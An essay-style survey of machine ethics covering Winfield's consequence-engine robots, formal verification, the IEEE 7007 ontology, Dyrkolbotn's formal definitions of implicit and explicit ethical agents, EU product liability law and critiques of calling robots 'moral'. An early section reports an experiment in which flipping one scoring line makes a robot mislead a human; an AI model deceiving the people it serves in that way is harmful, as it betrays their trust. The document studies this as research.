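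This reply attributes the ethics to the robot's designers rather than to the robot, which is close to Johnson's position. Like Beavers's definition, it is also too broad, since a stair gate instantiates somebody's good intentions too. If the robot should be called ethical and the gate shouldn't, the difference must be the robot's ability to predict and compare outcomes.

### Changing one line of the scoring

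A later experiment tested what that ability contributes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a woman playing a shell game, where she must guess which cup hides a ball. Her robot assistant has X-ray vision and can point to the right cup. They built a version with two Nao robots, one playing the human, and two positions on the floor that served as buttons. There was a reward for reaching the correct button and a penalty for reaching the wrong one. Only the assistant had information about which button was correct.

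The assistant had five options: go to the left button, go to the right button, point to the left, point to the right, or do nothing. About once a second, it inferred from the human's direction which button she was approaching. It then predicted where both of them would finish under each option, on the assumption that she would go wherever it pointed. It scored each predicted finishing place by the formula

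q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance from the wrong button. Someone who finishes on the wrong button gets a score of about 0.08, and someone who finishes a metre away from it gets more than 0.99.

Each option now had one score for the human and one for the assistant. A single line of code turned these into an overall score, and the assistant carried out the highest-scoring option if the options differed enough. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that calculated the overall score.

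| Version | Overall score | Human approaches the wrong button | Human approaches the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the correct button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

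The aggressive version gains nothing from the human's loss. It misleads her because a minus sign has made her worst outcome the highest-scoring one.

All three versions generate options, predict the results and pick the highest-scoring option in the same way, so the ability to foresee consequences can't be what makes the first one ethical. It differs from the others in whose outcomes count and whether they raise or lower the score, and a programmer decided both. Foresight doesn't make a person ethical either, since a swindler may read a victim as accurately as a friend would. But nobody can turn a friend into a swindler by editing one line of code, and a friend can object if someone tries.

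Even the ethical version uses a narrow definition of ethics, because its score takes only the player into account. If the person running the game were honest, a robot with X-ray vision would be helping the player cheat, yet it would score just as high.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that responsibility for a robot's good behaviour "must always lie with human beings". They consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling any that fail, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. Winfield at first thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed this risk, but he later changed his mind. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, he expresses serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

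### Proving that a robot keeps to its rules

If the ethics lies in the rules, engineers need a way to confirm that a robot follows them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a program they could examine by model checking, which explores a system's possible states to see whether a stated property always holds. They replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it, and verified that the model followed the principles they expected.

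Such a proof is more thorough than a series of trials, but it covers only what its language can express. The language used here could rank harm to humans above harm to robots, but it couldn't express an exception that lets a robot move slightly too close to a person to escape destruction. The system also depends on the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a child will stop, a robot can let her fall while following all its verified rules.

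Verification also can't establish whether the rules were good. To assess this, the Andersons proposed an ethical Turing test, in which ethicists say whether they would have made the same decisions as the machine. According to Winfield, Michael and colleagues, a panel of five ethicists agreed with one of the Andersons' systems between 75 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the type of case. The most contested cases were about whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change it. The panel was small, and another five ethicists might have disagreed about different cases.

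In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings, and of no explicit ethical agent in practical use. Work on checking such machines has continued. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) deals with machines that make ethical decisions by assessing risk. It reviews only earlier proposals that came with a formal evaluation, including the rebuilt consequence engine. A decade after the hole experiment, researchers still cite its software, but now as an example of how to check a machine against a specification.

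### IEEE 7007 and its vocabulary

Checking a specification is easier if everyone uses its terms the same way. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 7007-2021, in November 2021 and lists it as active. It is an ontology, which in computing means a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. According to IEEE (2021), developers can use it as a guideline or as a reference "taxonomy" so that engineers, ethicists and others understand one another. The definitions are written as logical axioms, so software can reason with them too.

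Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, who helped write the standard, explain its structure. A small set of top-level concepts supports four more specific ontologies:

- Norms and ethical principles, which covers the behaviour that people expect of a system and how norms constrain its plans.
- Data privacy and protection, which covers personal data and the people and organisations that handle it.
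- Transparency and accountability, which covers how a system explains its plans and actions.
- Ethical violation management, which covers how to detect and assess a breach and decide who is responsible.

The central terms mostly describe events and functions. A norm violation, for example, is "an Action Event reflecting failure to conform to the norm's rules of behavior". An autonomous transparent agent must have an "always available mechanism capable of reporting its behaviour, intentions, perceptions, goals, and constraints". Johnson might worry about the word "intentions", but a developer could satisfy this definition by displaying the robot's planned route.

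When a robot violates a norm, a separate process called responsibility ascription begins, in which an authority has to decide who is responsible and justify its conclusion with facts. The violation alone doesn't make the robot responsible. If a robot floor cleaner rolled towards a toddler on the landing, a monitoring program could record a norm violation straight away. Investigators might later find that the manufacturer had switched off a sensor to save power, and hold it responsible.

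Prestes and colleagues state that an autonomous system can't have any responsibility for breaking a legal norm, and that one that acts alone "cannot be ascribed responsibility for any type of norm violation". So even when they write of "ethically aware" agents, "agent" in this standard doesn't mean moral agent in Himma's sense.

They allow one exception. A system can share responsibility for a breach of certain ethical norms if its action caused the breach and it belongs to a team that humans direct. This is hard to justify, because joining a team gives a machine no new capacities. The exception makes more sense as a way to record which member's action caused the breach, but then "responsibility" is a misleading word.

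The standard covers robots in general, not any particular use, so it contains no stopping distances or pass marks. Two manufacturers could adopt its vocabulary and build robot cleaners that behave differently near stairs. IEEE has authorised a follow-on project, P7007.1, to define and classify the risks of AI systems, including software that doesn't control a robot. A buyer who wants to know whether a cleaner is safe around a toddler will still need a more specific document.

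### A specification for the floor cleaner

Such a document does not need the words "moral" or "ethical". The example below shows its form, with invented figures. The *stair zone* is the floor within 1 metre of the edge of the top step, and a *person* is any human or any test doll at least as big as a one-year-old.

1. If a person is in the stair zone and the cleaner is within 3 metres of the edge, the cleaner stops its wheels within half a second.
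2. The cleaner stays stopped until the stair zone has been free of people for five seconds.
3. The cleaner never pushes against anything with a force above 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water.
4. If the sensor that detects people fails or something covers it, the cleaner stops within half a second and sounds an alarm.
5. The cleaner records the time, sensor readings and motor commands for every stop, and keeps the records for 90 days.

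To test the first three requirements, engineers run the cleaner 600 times: 200 times with a standing doll, 200 with a crawling doll, and 200 with two dolls that enter the zone from opposite sides. The cleaner must succeed in all 600 runs to pass. The engineers include runs with two dolls because Winfield's robot saved one robot every time but often failed when there were two to save. They then test the fourth requirement by covering the sensor, and the fifth by comparing the records with a video.

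If the cleaner passes all 600 runs, and the runs are independent, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 200. That estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a child in a costume that the sensor can't recognise. A failure rate of 1 in 200 might also be far too high for a machine that goes past the stairs every day.

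The third requirement limits the damage when the sensor misses somebody. It follows an older approach to safety, which is to give a machine very little power to affect its surroundings. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, illustrates this approach with floor cleaners. A cleaner that can't push hard needs less judgement about how to move around people.

The specification doesn't require the cleaner to attempt a rescue, so the cleaner conforms even if it stands still two metres away while the toddler climbs over the top step. Winfield's robot would have tried to get in the way. The specification also omits the reasons for its rules. Fisher and colleagues distinguish how we ought to act from why, and ask whether a machine needs to get both right. This cleaner has only rules for how to act, so it can't recognise when stopping defeats their purpose. It might stop at the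 edge of the top step, where the toddler could trip over it and fall. It would still have met every requirement, and anyone investigating the accident would have to ask who decided that it should stop there.

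## A formal definition of implicit and explicit ethical agents

Trials with dolls can show that a cleaning robot conforms to its specification, but not whether it has made an ethical decision. In 2018, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues proposed a small mathematical model for distinguishing conformity from ethical decision-making. They use "ethical" to mean only meeting stated expectations, so the model doesn't require a theory of consciousness or of the good.

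For Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An explicit agent can work out for itself whether an action is acceptable, and may break a rule to serve the rule's purpose better. For example, a self-driving car might break a traffic rule to make a serious accident much less likely. They think the difference matters in court because they expect the law on defective products to work only for implicit agents.

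### What they reject in Moor

The words "implicit" and "explicit" come from Moor, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that he never clarifies what "ethical" means. If it means following an ethical theory, it is hard to say when a machine has implemented one. Describing a calculator as maximising the utility of correct arithmetic does not make it a utilitarian. They think the same is true of a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the highest. A person who always gets the sums wrong may still be a utilitarian, because she is trying to apply the principle. By this reasoning, Winfield's robot, which scored predicted positions and chose the best, would be an implicit agent, although Winfield counts it as explicit.

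They also object that applying Moor's distinction requires examining a machine's internal logic. Many modern systems are too complex and opaque for that, so a regulator couldn't use his categories. They want a definition that an outside observer can apply.

They don't keep to this consistently. They deny that the number-picking machine is explicit because of how it reaches its answer. They also admit that classifying machines by behaviour alone will be "somewhat arbitrary". A car that always swerves to avoid people because its programmers programmed it to hasn't concluded that it is right to risk a passenger's life for a pedestrian's. As a compromise, they let the observer form a theory of how the machine decides and test it against what the machine does.

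They don't accept a machine's own explanations as a substitute for such a theory. They rely on Dietrich and List, who pointed out that different ethical theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons. A machine could therefore give a respectable reason for everything it did, even if that reason had nothing to do with what caused its behaviour.

### A theory that predicts, without a guarantee

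Before giving a formal definition, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues state two conditions for calling a machine explicitly ethical in a particular choice. First, an observer must have a theory of which actions count as ethical, and this theory must partly predict what the machine does, better than any other known theory. Second, the observer must be unable to guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that is ethical under that theory.

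Suppose we can predict the floor cleaner's movements better by assuming that it avoids whatever might hurt a child than by assuming that it takes the shortest route. It is an explicit ethical agent if nobody can guarantee that it will always avoid hurting children, and an implicit one if engineers can list every situation it could face and prove that it never pushes a toddler. A learning system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory is autonomous enough to be an explicit ethical agent, but not ethical enough.

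These conditions require different checks. Engineers have to show that an implicit agent never behaves in certain ways, and that an explicit agent always takes certain considerations into account when making decisions. They also have to keep revising their theory of the explicit agent's behaviour, much as people do with one another.

The classification depends on what the observer knows. If engineers found a proof of safety, the cleaner would stop being an explicit agent even though the machine hadn't changed, just as Menace stopped being an agent for anyone who looked inside the matchboxes. Under these conditions, unpredictability also counts as a sign of autonomy, whatever its source. A cleaner that avoids toddlers except when a loose wire slips would meet both conditions, but the wire doesn't give it any ethical independence. The formal model is meant to address this by separating defects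 from other bad actions.

### Actions, permissions and defects

The model describes one moment of choice. It compares the agent's view of its options with the view of an observer, whose judgements represent our expectations. In practice, the agent's view may be its developer's. Two actions are ethically equivalent for the agent or the observer if that party sees no ethical difference between them.

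| Symbol | Meaning | The cleaner near the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the actions available | Stop, steer round the toddler, bump a toy, push the toddler |
| ∼α | Ethical equivalence for the agent | Stopping and steering are equivalent |
| ∼β | Ethical equivalence for the observer | Stopping and steering are equivalent |
| Gα | The actions that the agent treats as permitted | Stop, steer |
| Gβ | The actions that the observer permits | Stop, steer |
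| C | The actions that count as evidence of a defect | Depends on what the manufacturer has promised |

Every action is equivalent to itself. Neither bumping a toy nor pushing a toddler is equivalent to any other action, since hurting a child is much worse than knocking over a toy.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues make two assumptions about the observer. An observer who permits an action also permits every action equivalent to it, and never permits an action that counts as a defect. In symbols:

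if x is in Gβ and x ∼β y, then y is in Gβ;

C ∩ Gβ = ∅.

### The two definitions

In the version of the paper on the conference's website, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define a machine as *implicitly ethical* in a given choice if it meets three conditions, which we can name as follows:

- Uniformity: the observer regards all the actions that the machine permits as equivalent, so x ∼β y for all x and y in Gα.
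- Full guarantee: the defects are exactly the actions that the machine doesn't permit, so A \ Gα = C.
- Conformity: the observer permits everything that the machine permits, so Gα ⊆ Gβ.

Uniformity means that the machine has no ethical choice left to make. Once pushing and bumping are ruled out, stopping and steering are ethically equivalent. The full guarantee represents the manufacturer's promise that nothing unethical will happen. It also changes the informal idea slightly, because pushing the toddler remains among the actions in A, so an implicit agent can still do wrong, but only if it malfunctions.

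A machine is *explicitly ethical* if it meets three different conditions:

- Agent's match: if the machine permits an action, it permits everything that the observer regards as equivalent. If x is in Gα and x ∼β y, then y is in Gα.
- Observer's match: if the observer permits an action, the observer permits everything that the machine regards as equivalent. If x is in Gβ and x ∼α y, then y is in Gβ.
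- Room for wrongdoing: at least one action is neither permitted by the observer nor a defect, so (A \ Gβ) \ C ≠ ∅.

The two matching conditions are meant to capture discernment, the ability to sort actions by their ethical status. A cleaner that treated stopping and pushing as equivalent would fail, because the observer permits one and forbids the other. But the conditions don't require the machine to behave well. A cleaner could sort its options just as we do and then permit only the bad ones. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this, since for them explicit agency is about how an agent reasons, not what it decides. However, a buyer would probably expect a machine labelled "explicitly ethical" to behave well.

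They prove that no machine can meet both definitions in the same choice. A short version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine meets both. Because there is room for wrongdoing, some action x is outside both Gβ and C.
2. By the full guarantee, every action outside Gα is in C. Since x is not in C, it must be in Gα.
3. By conformity, everything in Gα is also in Gβ, so x is in Gβ.
4. But x was outside Gβ, so no such machine exists.

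The paper's proof is slightly different because it assumes that the observer never permits a defect. It shows that the two classes don't overlap, but it leaves open whether some machines belong to neither.

### One cleaner, two promises

Suppose the manufacturer promises that its cleaner will neither bump toys nor push toddlers. C then contains both bad actions. The cleaner permits stopping and steering, which the observer considers equivalent, so it meets uniformity. It rules out exactly the defects, and the observer permits everything it permits, so it is implicitly ethical. It can't be explicitly ethical, because every action the observer forbids is a defect.

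If the manufacturer removes toys from the promise, C contains only the push. The full guarantee then fails, because the cleaner still rules out bumping toys, which is no longer a defect. The matching conditions still hold because the cleaner and the observer sort the actions identically. Wrongdoing is also possible now, because bumping a toy is forbidden without being a defect. The same cleaner is therefore explicitly ethical.

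Neither the software nor the cleaner's behaviour has changed. This is a strange result for a model meant to describe an ability of the machine. In the model's defence, promises can be evidence of ability, because a company that can't promise to avoid toys often has a less predictable cleaner. But companies also limit their promises to save money.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also describe C as whatever we can explain in terms of a defect in a given situation. On that reading, an investigator or a court could decide what C contains, and the manufacturer couldn't change the classification by rewriting its guarantee. But the classification would still depend on someone's view of what counts as a defect, and two cleaners that made decisions in the same way could fall into different classes.

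### A cleaner that is too cautious

The definition given by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doesn't let an implicit agent allow itself only some of the acceptable actions in order to be cautious. However, they also write that an implicit agent treats "a subset of the actions that are objectively permitted" as permitted, which suggests that it could.

By assumption, no action that the observer permits is a defect. Under the full guarantee, every action outside Gα is a defect, so every action the observer permits must be inside Gα. The machine therefore permits everything the observer permits, and by conformity it permits nothing else, so Gα = Gβ for every implicit agent.

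A cleaner that always stopped near a toddler and never steered round him would not count as implicitly ethical under this test if the observer thought steering was equally acceptable. It would not count as explicitly ethical either, because it permits stopping but not steering. Yet the specification in the previous section required it to always stop, and most engineers would call that prudent.

Uniformity makes the problem worse. An implicit agent permits everything the observer permits, and all of those actions must be equivalent, so the observer can't consider any permitted action better than another. Suppose the cleaner could also stop and sound an alarm for the parents, and the observer allowed both options but thought this was better than just stopping. Then no machine could be implicitly ethical in that choice, however safe it was. The definition would exclude many ordinary situations,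 because people often think one acceptable action is kinder or more helpful than another.

### A cleaner with no ethical categories

The explicit definition has the opposite fault, because it includes machines it should exclude. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that if nobody can distil ethical categories from a machine, its equivalence relation is the same as the observer's and Gα is empty.

Imagine a cleaner that learned to pick up dust by trial and error. Nothing in it corresponds to a difference between a toddler and a cushion, and its manufacturer promises nothing about either toys or children, so C is empty. We can check it against the explicit definition:

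1. The agent's match only restricts a machine that permits something. Gα is empty, so the condition holds automatically.
2. The observer's match holds because the cleaner has borrowed the observer's own relation, and the observer already permits everything equivalent to a permitted action.
3. There is room for wrongdoing, because the observer forbids bumping and pushing, and neither is a defect.

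The cleaner is explicitly ethical. This contradicts the informal account, in which a learning system that fits no ethical theory isn't an explicit agent.

The informal account of the floor cleaner also conflicts with the formal definition. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that can't guarantee how the cleaner will behave near toddlers, and suggest marking it as implicitly ethical so that people will supervise it. But if pushing a toddler is not a defect, the full guarantee requires the cleaner to permit it, and conformity then requires the observer to permit it too. The observer doesn't, so the cleaner can't be implicitly ethical.

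Requiring an explicit agent to permit at least one action isn't enough to repair the definition. A machine could permit all four actions and treat no two of them as equivalent. It would satisfy the agent's match because it permits everything, and the observer's match because each action is equivalent only to itself. We would have to add that an explicit agent must forbid at least one action. Together, the two requirements would exclude machines that permit nothing or everything, but they would also exclude a machine that understood our categories perfectly and didn't care, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably want to count as explicit.

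| Version of the cleaner | Gα | C | Class under the 2018 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its maker's promise covers toys and toddlers | Stop, steer | Bump, push | Implicit |
| Its maker's promise covers toddlers only | Stop, steer | Push | Explicit |
| It always stops | Stop | Bump, push | Neither |
| It has no ethical categories, and its maker promises nothing | Empty | Empty | Explicit |

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call their classification "quite preliminary". The basic idea doesn't depend on these particular formulas, but they were meant to make it precise.

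### Later versions of the distinction

Later writers have mostly kept the distinction and restated it in words. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (August 2018), Dennis and Slavkovik describe implicit agents as those that don't use their autonomy to make moral judgements. They prefer such agents because developers can evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances about them. They reserve explicit agents for settings too complex or unpredictable for developers to do this. Their advice is useful to designers but doesn't solve the formal problems.

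*Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) comes closer to repairing the definition. Slavkovik writes that both kinds of agent are aware enough of their situation to recognise that a moral decision is needed. An implicit agent then leaves the decision to a human operator or follows information that people have supplied, while an explicit agent makes the decision autonomously. The cleaner that can't tell toddlers from cushions would rightly belong to neither class. However, the awareness requirement would also exclude the toaster, which was used in 2018 as an example of an implicit agent, and Slavkovik doesn't state the requirement formally.

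*Immune Moral Models?* (2021) adopts the 2018 paper's idea that an explicit agent knows what is ethical but has enough autonomy to do otherwise, and must have a good reason if it does. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) calls a system explicitly ethical if it considers questions of right and wrong when making decisions. Slides from the University of Edinburgh compare an implicitly ethical agent to a prisoner whose circumstances allow only good actions.

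These versions avoid the odd results above, mainly because they describe what the machine knows or considers rather than what its maker has promised. But anyone who applies them has to find out how the machine makes decisions, and this difficulty led Dyrkolbotn and colleagues to reject Moor's approach.

### The argument about product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that this works for implicit agents because violating an expectation is evidence of a defect. They say we can't conclude that an explicit agent is defective when it violates an expectation, because its makers designed it to decide for itself.

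Dyrkolbotn and colleagues see two ways to respond. Lawmakers could make product liability much stricter, and might even stop requiring a verifiable causal link. The researchers fear that this would discourage research on explicit agents and shield the technology from scrutiny, since a court that always makes the manufacturer pay has little reason to ask how the machine works. They prefer the second option, which is to judge the machine's own behaviour by a standard of care similar to the one courts use to decide whether a person was negligent.

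The European Union has since rewritten its product liability law, so we can compare their prediction with a statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products from before that date, so a cleaner that went on sale on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start one day earlier.

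### Who decides what a defect is?

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of what the manufacturer promised. A contract can't limit liability to the injured person. In the preamble to the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lawmakers add that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a label telling parents to supervise the cleaner would not be enough to protect its manufacturer.

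This undermines the use of the formal model as a guide to liability. The cleaner that never pushes toddlers but sometimes bumps toys is explicitly ethical by the 2018 definition. Yet if it did push a toddler down the stairs, the child's family could bring an ordinary claim for a defective product. A court would probably treat only the push as evidence of a defect, because the public is hardly entitled to expect that no cleaner will ever bump a toy.

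The argument is also circular. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want to use the classification to decide when the law on defects is adequate, but we have to know what counts as a defect before we can classify the machine.

Their informal argument, that an unpredictable machine can do harm without being defective, doesn't have this problem. But the European Union states in the same preamble that if a company designs a product that can start behaving unexpectedly, it should still have to pay when that behaviour hurts somebody. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale through software within their control, including machine-learning algorithms. If the cleaner learned in somebody's home that the quickest route ran past the toddler's feet, its manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by showing that the cleaner hadn't behaved this way in the factory.

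### An explicit cleaner with a good excuse

The case is harder when the cleaner makes a defensible choice. Suppose it sees a toddler crawling towards the stairs, predicts that he will fall, and drives in front of him. He climbs over it and falls anyway. If records from thousands of homes showed that such interventions prevented many more falls than they caused, a court might decide that the cleaner was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. The toddler would then get no compensation under the directive, although his family might have a claim under other national rules.

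Dyrkolbotn and colleagues predicted this kind of gap, but their own proposal might not close it. Under a standard of care, the cleaner would not have been negligent if it had acted as a careful agent would. If it had acted carelessly, a court could well find that it also lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. The two approaches would often produce the same result.

The manufacturer's marketing could matter here. Courts in the European Union must consider, among other circumstances, whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The cleaner would be harder to defend if the company had sold it as a guardian for toddlers than if it had sold it to pick up dust.

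### Proof, and the limits of the directive

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the product is an opaque AI system. The European Union keeps the causal link, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues thought a strict regime might have to drop. But courts must presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. According to the preamble to the European Union's law, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof would be too difficult.

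The directive also gives some protection against the secrecy that worried Dyrkolbotn and colleagues. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Judges can still keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn less than the claimant does.

Manufacturers are still not liable if they prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence could matter for machines that learn, because a manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered what its cleaner would do. But the defence concerns whether the defect could be discovered, so a company that knew its cleaner behaved unpredictably near children would have difficulty relying on it, even if it could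 not predict each movement. Courts have not yet decided how widely the argument applies.

Product liability also covers only certain kinds of harm: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger it by themselves. If the cleaner filmed the toddler and sent the pictures to an advertiser, that would violate an ethical expectation, but the toddler's family would need another law to get compensation. They would need one whether a programmer had written an instruction to send the pictures or the cleaner had itself calculated that sending them was useful. This gap in the directive depends on the type of harm, not on whether the agent is implicit or explicit.

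Judging the machine's own conduct may still have a place in the law. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency, so we can ask whether an AI system might be a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one. Fourie thinks this matters more when a system pursues instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to other goals, because its actions are then harder to attribute to particular people.

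Dyrkolbotn and colleagues likewise don't think a standard of care would require treating machines as persons, though they mention that legal personhood might be a convenient way to spread the costs of accidents. Somebody would still have to provide the money, since a floor cleaner has no money of its own. Courts could use their idea more modestly, by comparing the cleaner with a careful one when deciding whether it was defective, and making the manufacturer pay if it was.

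## Whether calling machines moral misleads people

Calling a robot floor cleaner an ethical agent doesn't change who pays for an accident under the European Union's liability rules, but it may change what people expect of the robot. A parent who reads "moral robot" on the box might be more willing to leave it near a toddler than one who reads "stops when it detects a person near the stairs".

Several critics of machine ethics want researchers to choose stricter words because, they claim, calling machines "moral" or "ethical" credits them with abilities they lack and changes how people judge them. We need experiments as well as arguments about meaning to assess the claim about people's judgments.

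### Guilt as a number

The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the best-known version of the argument while calling for a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls words such as "ethical" and "humane" "linguistic Trojan horses" when people apply them to machines. A reader who accepts one of these words tends to accept the many other human concepts connected to it. Someone who agrees that a robot is humane may then assume that it can show mercy, although nothing in its software corresponds to mercy.

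Sharkey's main example is Ronald Arkin's design for a military robot with an artificial conscience, which includes a function for guilt. In the software, guilt is a single number that goes up whenever the system registers an ethical violation, and the system relies on humans to report these. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the robot stops firing:

if V(guilt) > Max(guilt), then P(l-ethical) = ∅.

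The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so the robot has no lethal actions it can choose. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat that turns off the heating at a certain temperature. A person who feels guilty knows that she has failed to meet an obligation, but a number passing a threshold involves no such awareness. Sharkey suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. It would serve engineers just as well, since it describes exactly what the function does.

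The worry is older than military robots. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, complained that programmers used "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND that described what they hoped the code would do rather than what it did. He suggested renaming the code something like G0034 and seeing whether other people were still convinced that it implemented understanding. Arkin's guilt function would do badly on this test, because few people who saw only a counter and a threshold would guess that they represented guilt.

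Sharkey also imagines a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating until elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat permanently set to a safe temperature. We wouldn't call the thermostat ethical, or say it had started behaving unethically if somebody changed the setting. The people who required it made the moral decision. Sharkey grants that robots are more complex but thinks they also just follow instructions.

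The comparison with a thermostat is convincing for a cash machine or a robot cleaner with a single stopping rule. It is less convincing for a machine that weighs a patient's wishes against her health, because a thermostat doesn't balance competing considerations. Sharkey can still ask whether the word "moral" accurately describes how that machine works.

He fears that politicians and commanders who believe in guilty or compassionate robots will expect technology to solve the moral problems of automated killing and see less need for a ban. A US Department of Defense task force raised the related concern that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement.

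Some of Sharkey's own anecdotes suggest that changing the words would solve only part of the problem. In the 1990s, a US colonel stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot that stamped on each mine it found and lost a leg every time. He felt the test was inhumane. Soldiers have taken bomb-disposal robots fishing and put rods in their grippers. These people seem to have responded to how the robots moved or to the time they had spent with them, so stricter wording would probably have made little difference.

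### "Moral" or only "safe"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, use Sharkey's argument to criticise machine ethics more generally. They examine the reasons researchers give for building AMAs, one of which is to prevent harm. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, for example, had claimed that the only way to minimise harm to humans is to build morally competent robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations.

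Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines in other ways. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They argue that if an AMA is another device for preventing injuries, the topic is safety, but ethics also includes rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life. They conclude that machine ethicists must explain what makes their machines moral "above and beyond 'safe'", or stop using the word.

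They add that the word "moral" encourages users to believe that a robot may care about them. This could help a company sell more robots, but would draw buyers into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. Their distinction between trust and reliance helps explain the danger. We are disappointed when something we rely on fails, but we feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us. A patient who thinks her care robot is moral might trust it as she would a nurse, and tell it things she would never type into a form.

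They propose calling such machines "safe robots" and want a moratorium on the sale of robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. A manufacturer might try to avoid the moratorium by deleting the claim and selling the same robot. That would remove the misleading word but not any danger from the robot's decisions.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also give examples of moral questions that go beyond safety. In one, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it may harm her health, but refusing restricts her freedom. In another, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. They use these cases to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. This difficulty is a reason for caution about building such a machine, but a machine designed to handle these cases would still need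 a more informative description than "safe".

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, ask when researchers may say that an artificial agent makes ethical decisions. They examine the publicity around the experiment in which a robot tried to keep other robots from falling into a hole. New Scientist ran the headline "Ethical trap: robot paralysed by choice of who to save". The robot's dithering was only a side effect of how its program recalculated its moves, but "paralysed" suggests a person torn between saving two lives.

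All computing systems make decisions in the sense that they choose between options. For Miller and colleagues, an ethical decision must also be part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise. They conclude that it was misleading to suggest the robot made ethical decisions. Their criterion is debatable, since an old judge who has stopped learning surely still makes ethical decisions. But we can reject it and still accept that the headline gave readers the wrong idea of why the robot failed.

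### What the defenders answer

Eight researchers and commentators reply separately to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues. Adam Poulsen gives the clearest example of a task for which safety is not enough. He thinks that a surgical robot needs only to be safe, because it could injure a patient if it changed its behaviour for ethical reasons during an operation, but that a care robot needs more, because good care depends on what the individual patient values. An elderly man who values company could suffer if his robot brought him meals on time but never recognised that he needed to see people. Poulsen would let such a robot make ethical decisions, but only in limited situations chosen beforehand.

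This is a good reason to build a robot that responds to patients' values, but not yet a reason to call it moral, since "adjusts its care to each patient's values" would describe it more precisely. Patients who heard it called "moral" might also not realise how much Poulsen intends to limit its freedom.

Ben Byford's reply is more clearly about engineering. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had objected that if every device that could do harm needed moral reasoning, internet-connected fridges and kettles would need it too. Byford suggests that an AMA could run on a central hub and support the safety rules of all the devices in a network. He may be right, but his suggestion doesn't settle what the hub should be called.

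Fabio Fossa defends research on AMAs but shares much of the critics' concern about language. He thinks that word choice often hinders the debate, and that it would help to discuss how the meanings of "agency" and "morality" change when applied to machines. Researchers could then keep the word "moral" and explain what they mean by it. This may work in a journal, where there is room for a definition, but shoppers who see the word on a box won't get the explanation.

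In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply by reserving the term "AMA" for Moor's explicit and full ethical agents. A kettle with a circuit breaker is safe by design, so they classify it as an implicit agent and exclude it. They interpret the demand for safe robots as a demand to build only implicit agents.

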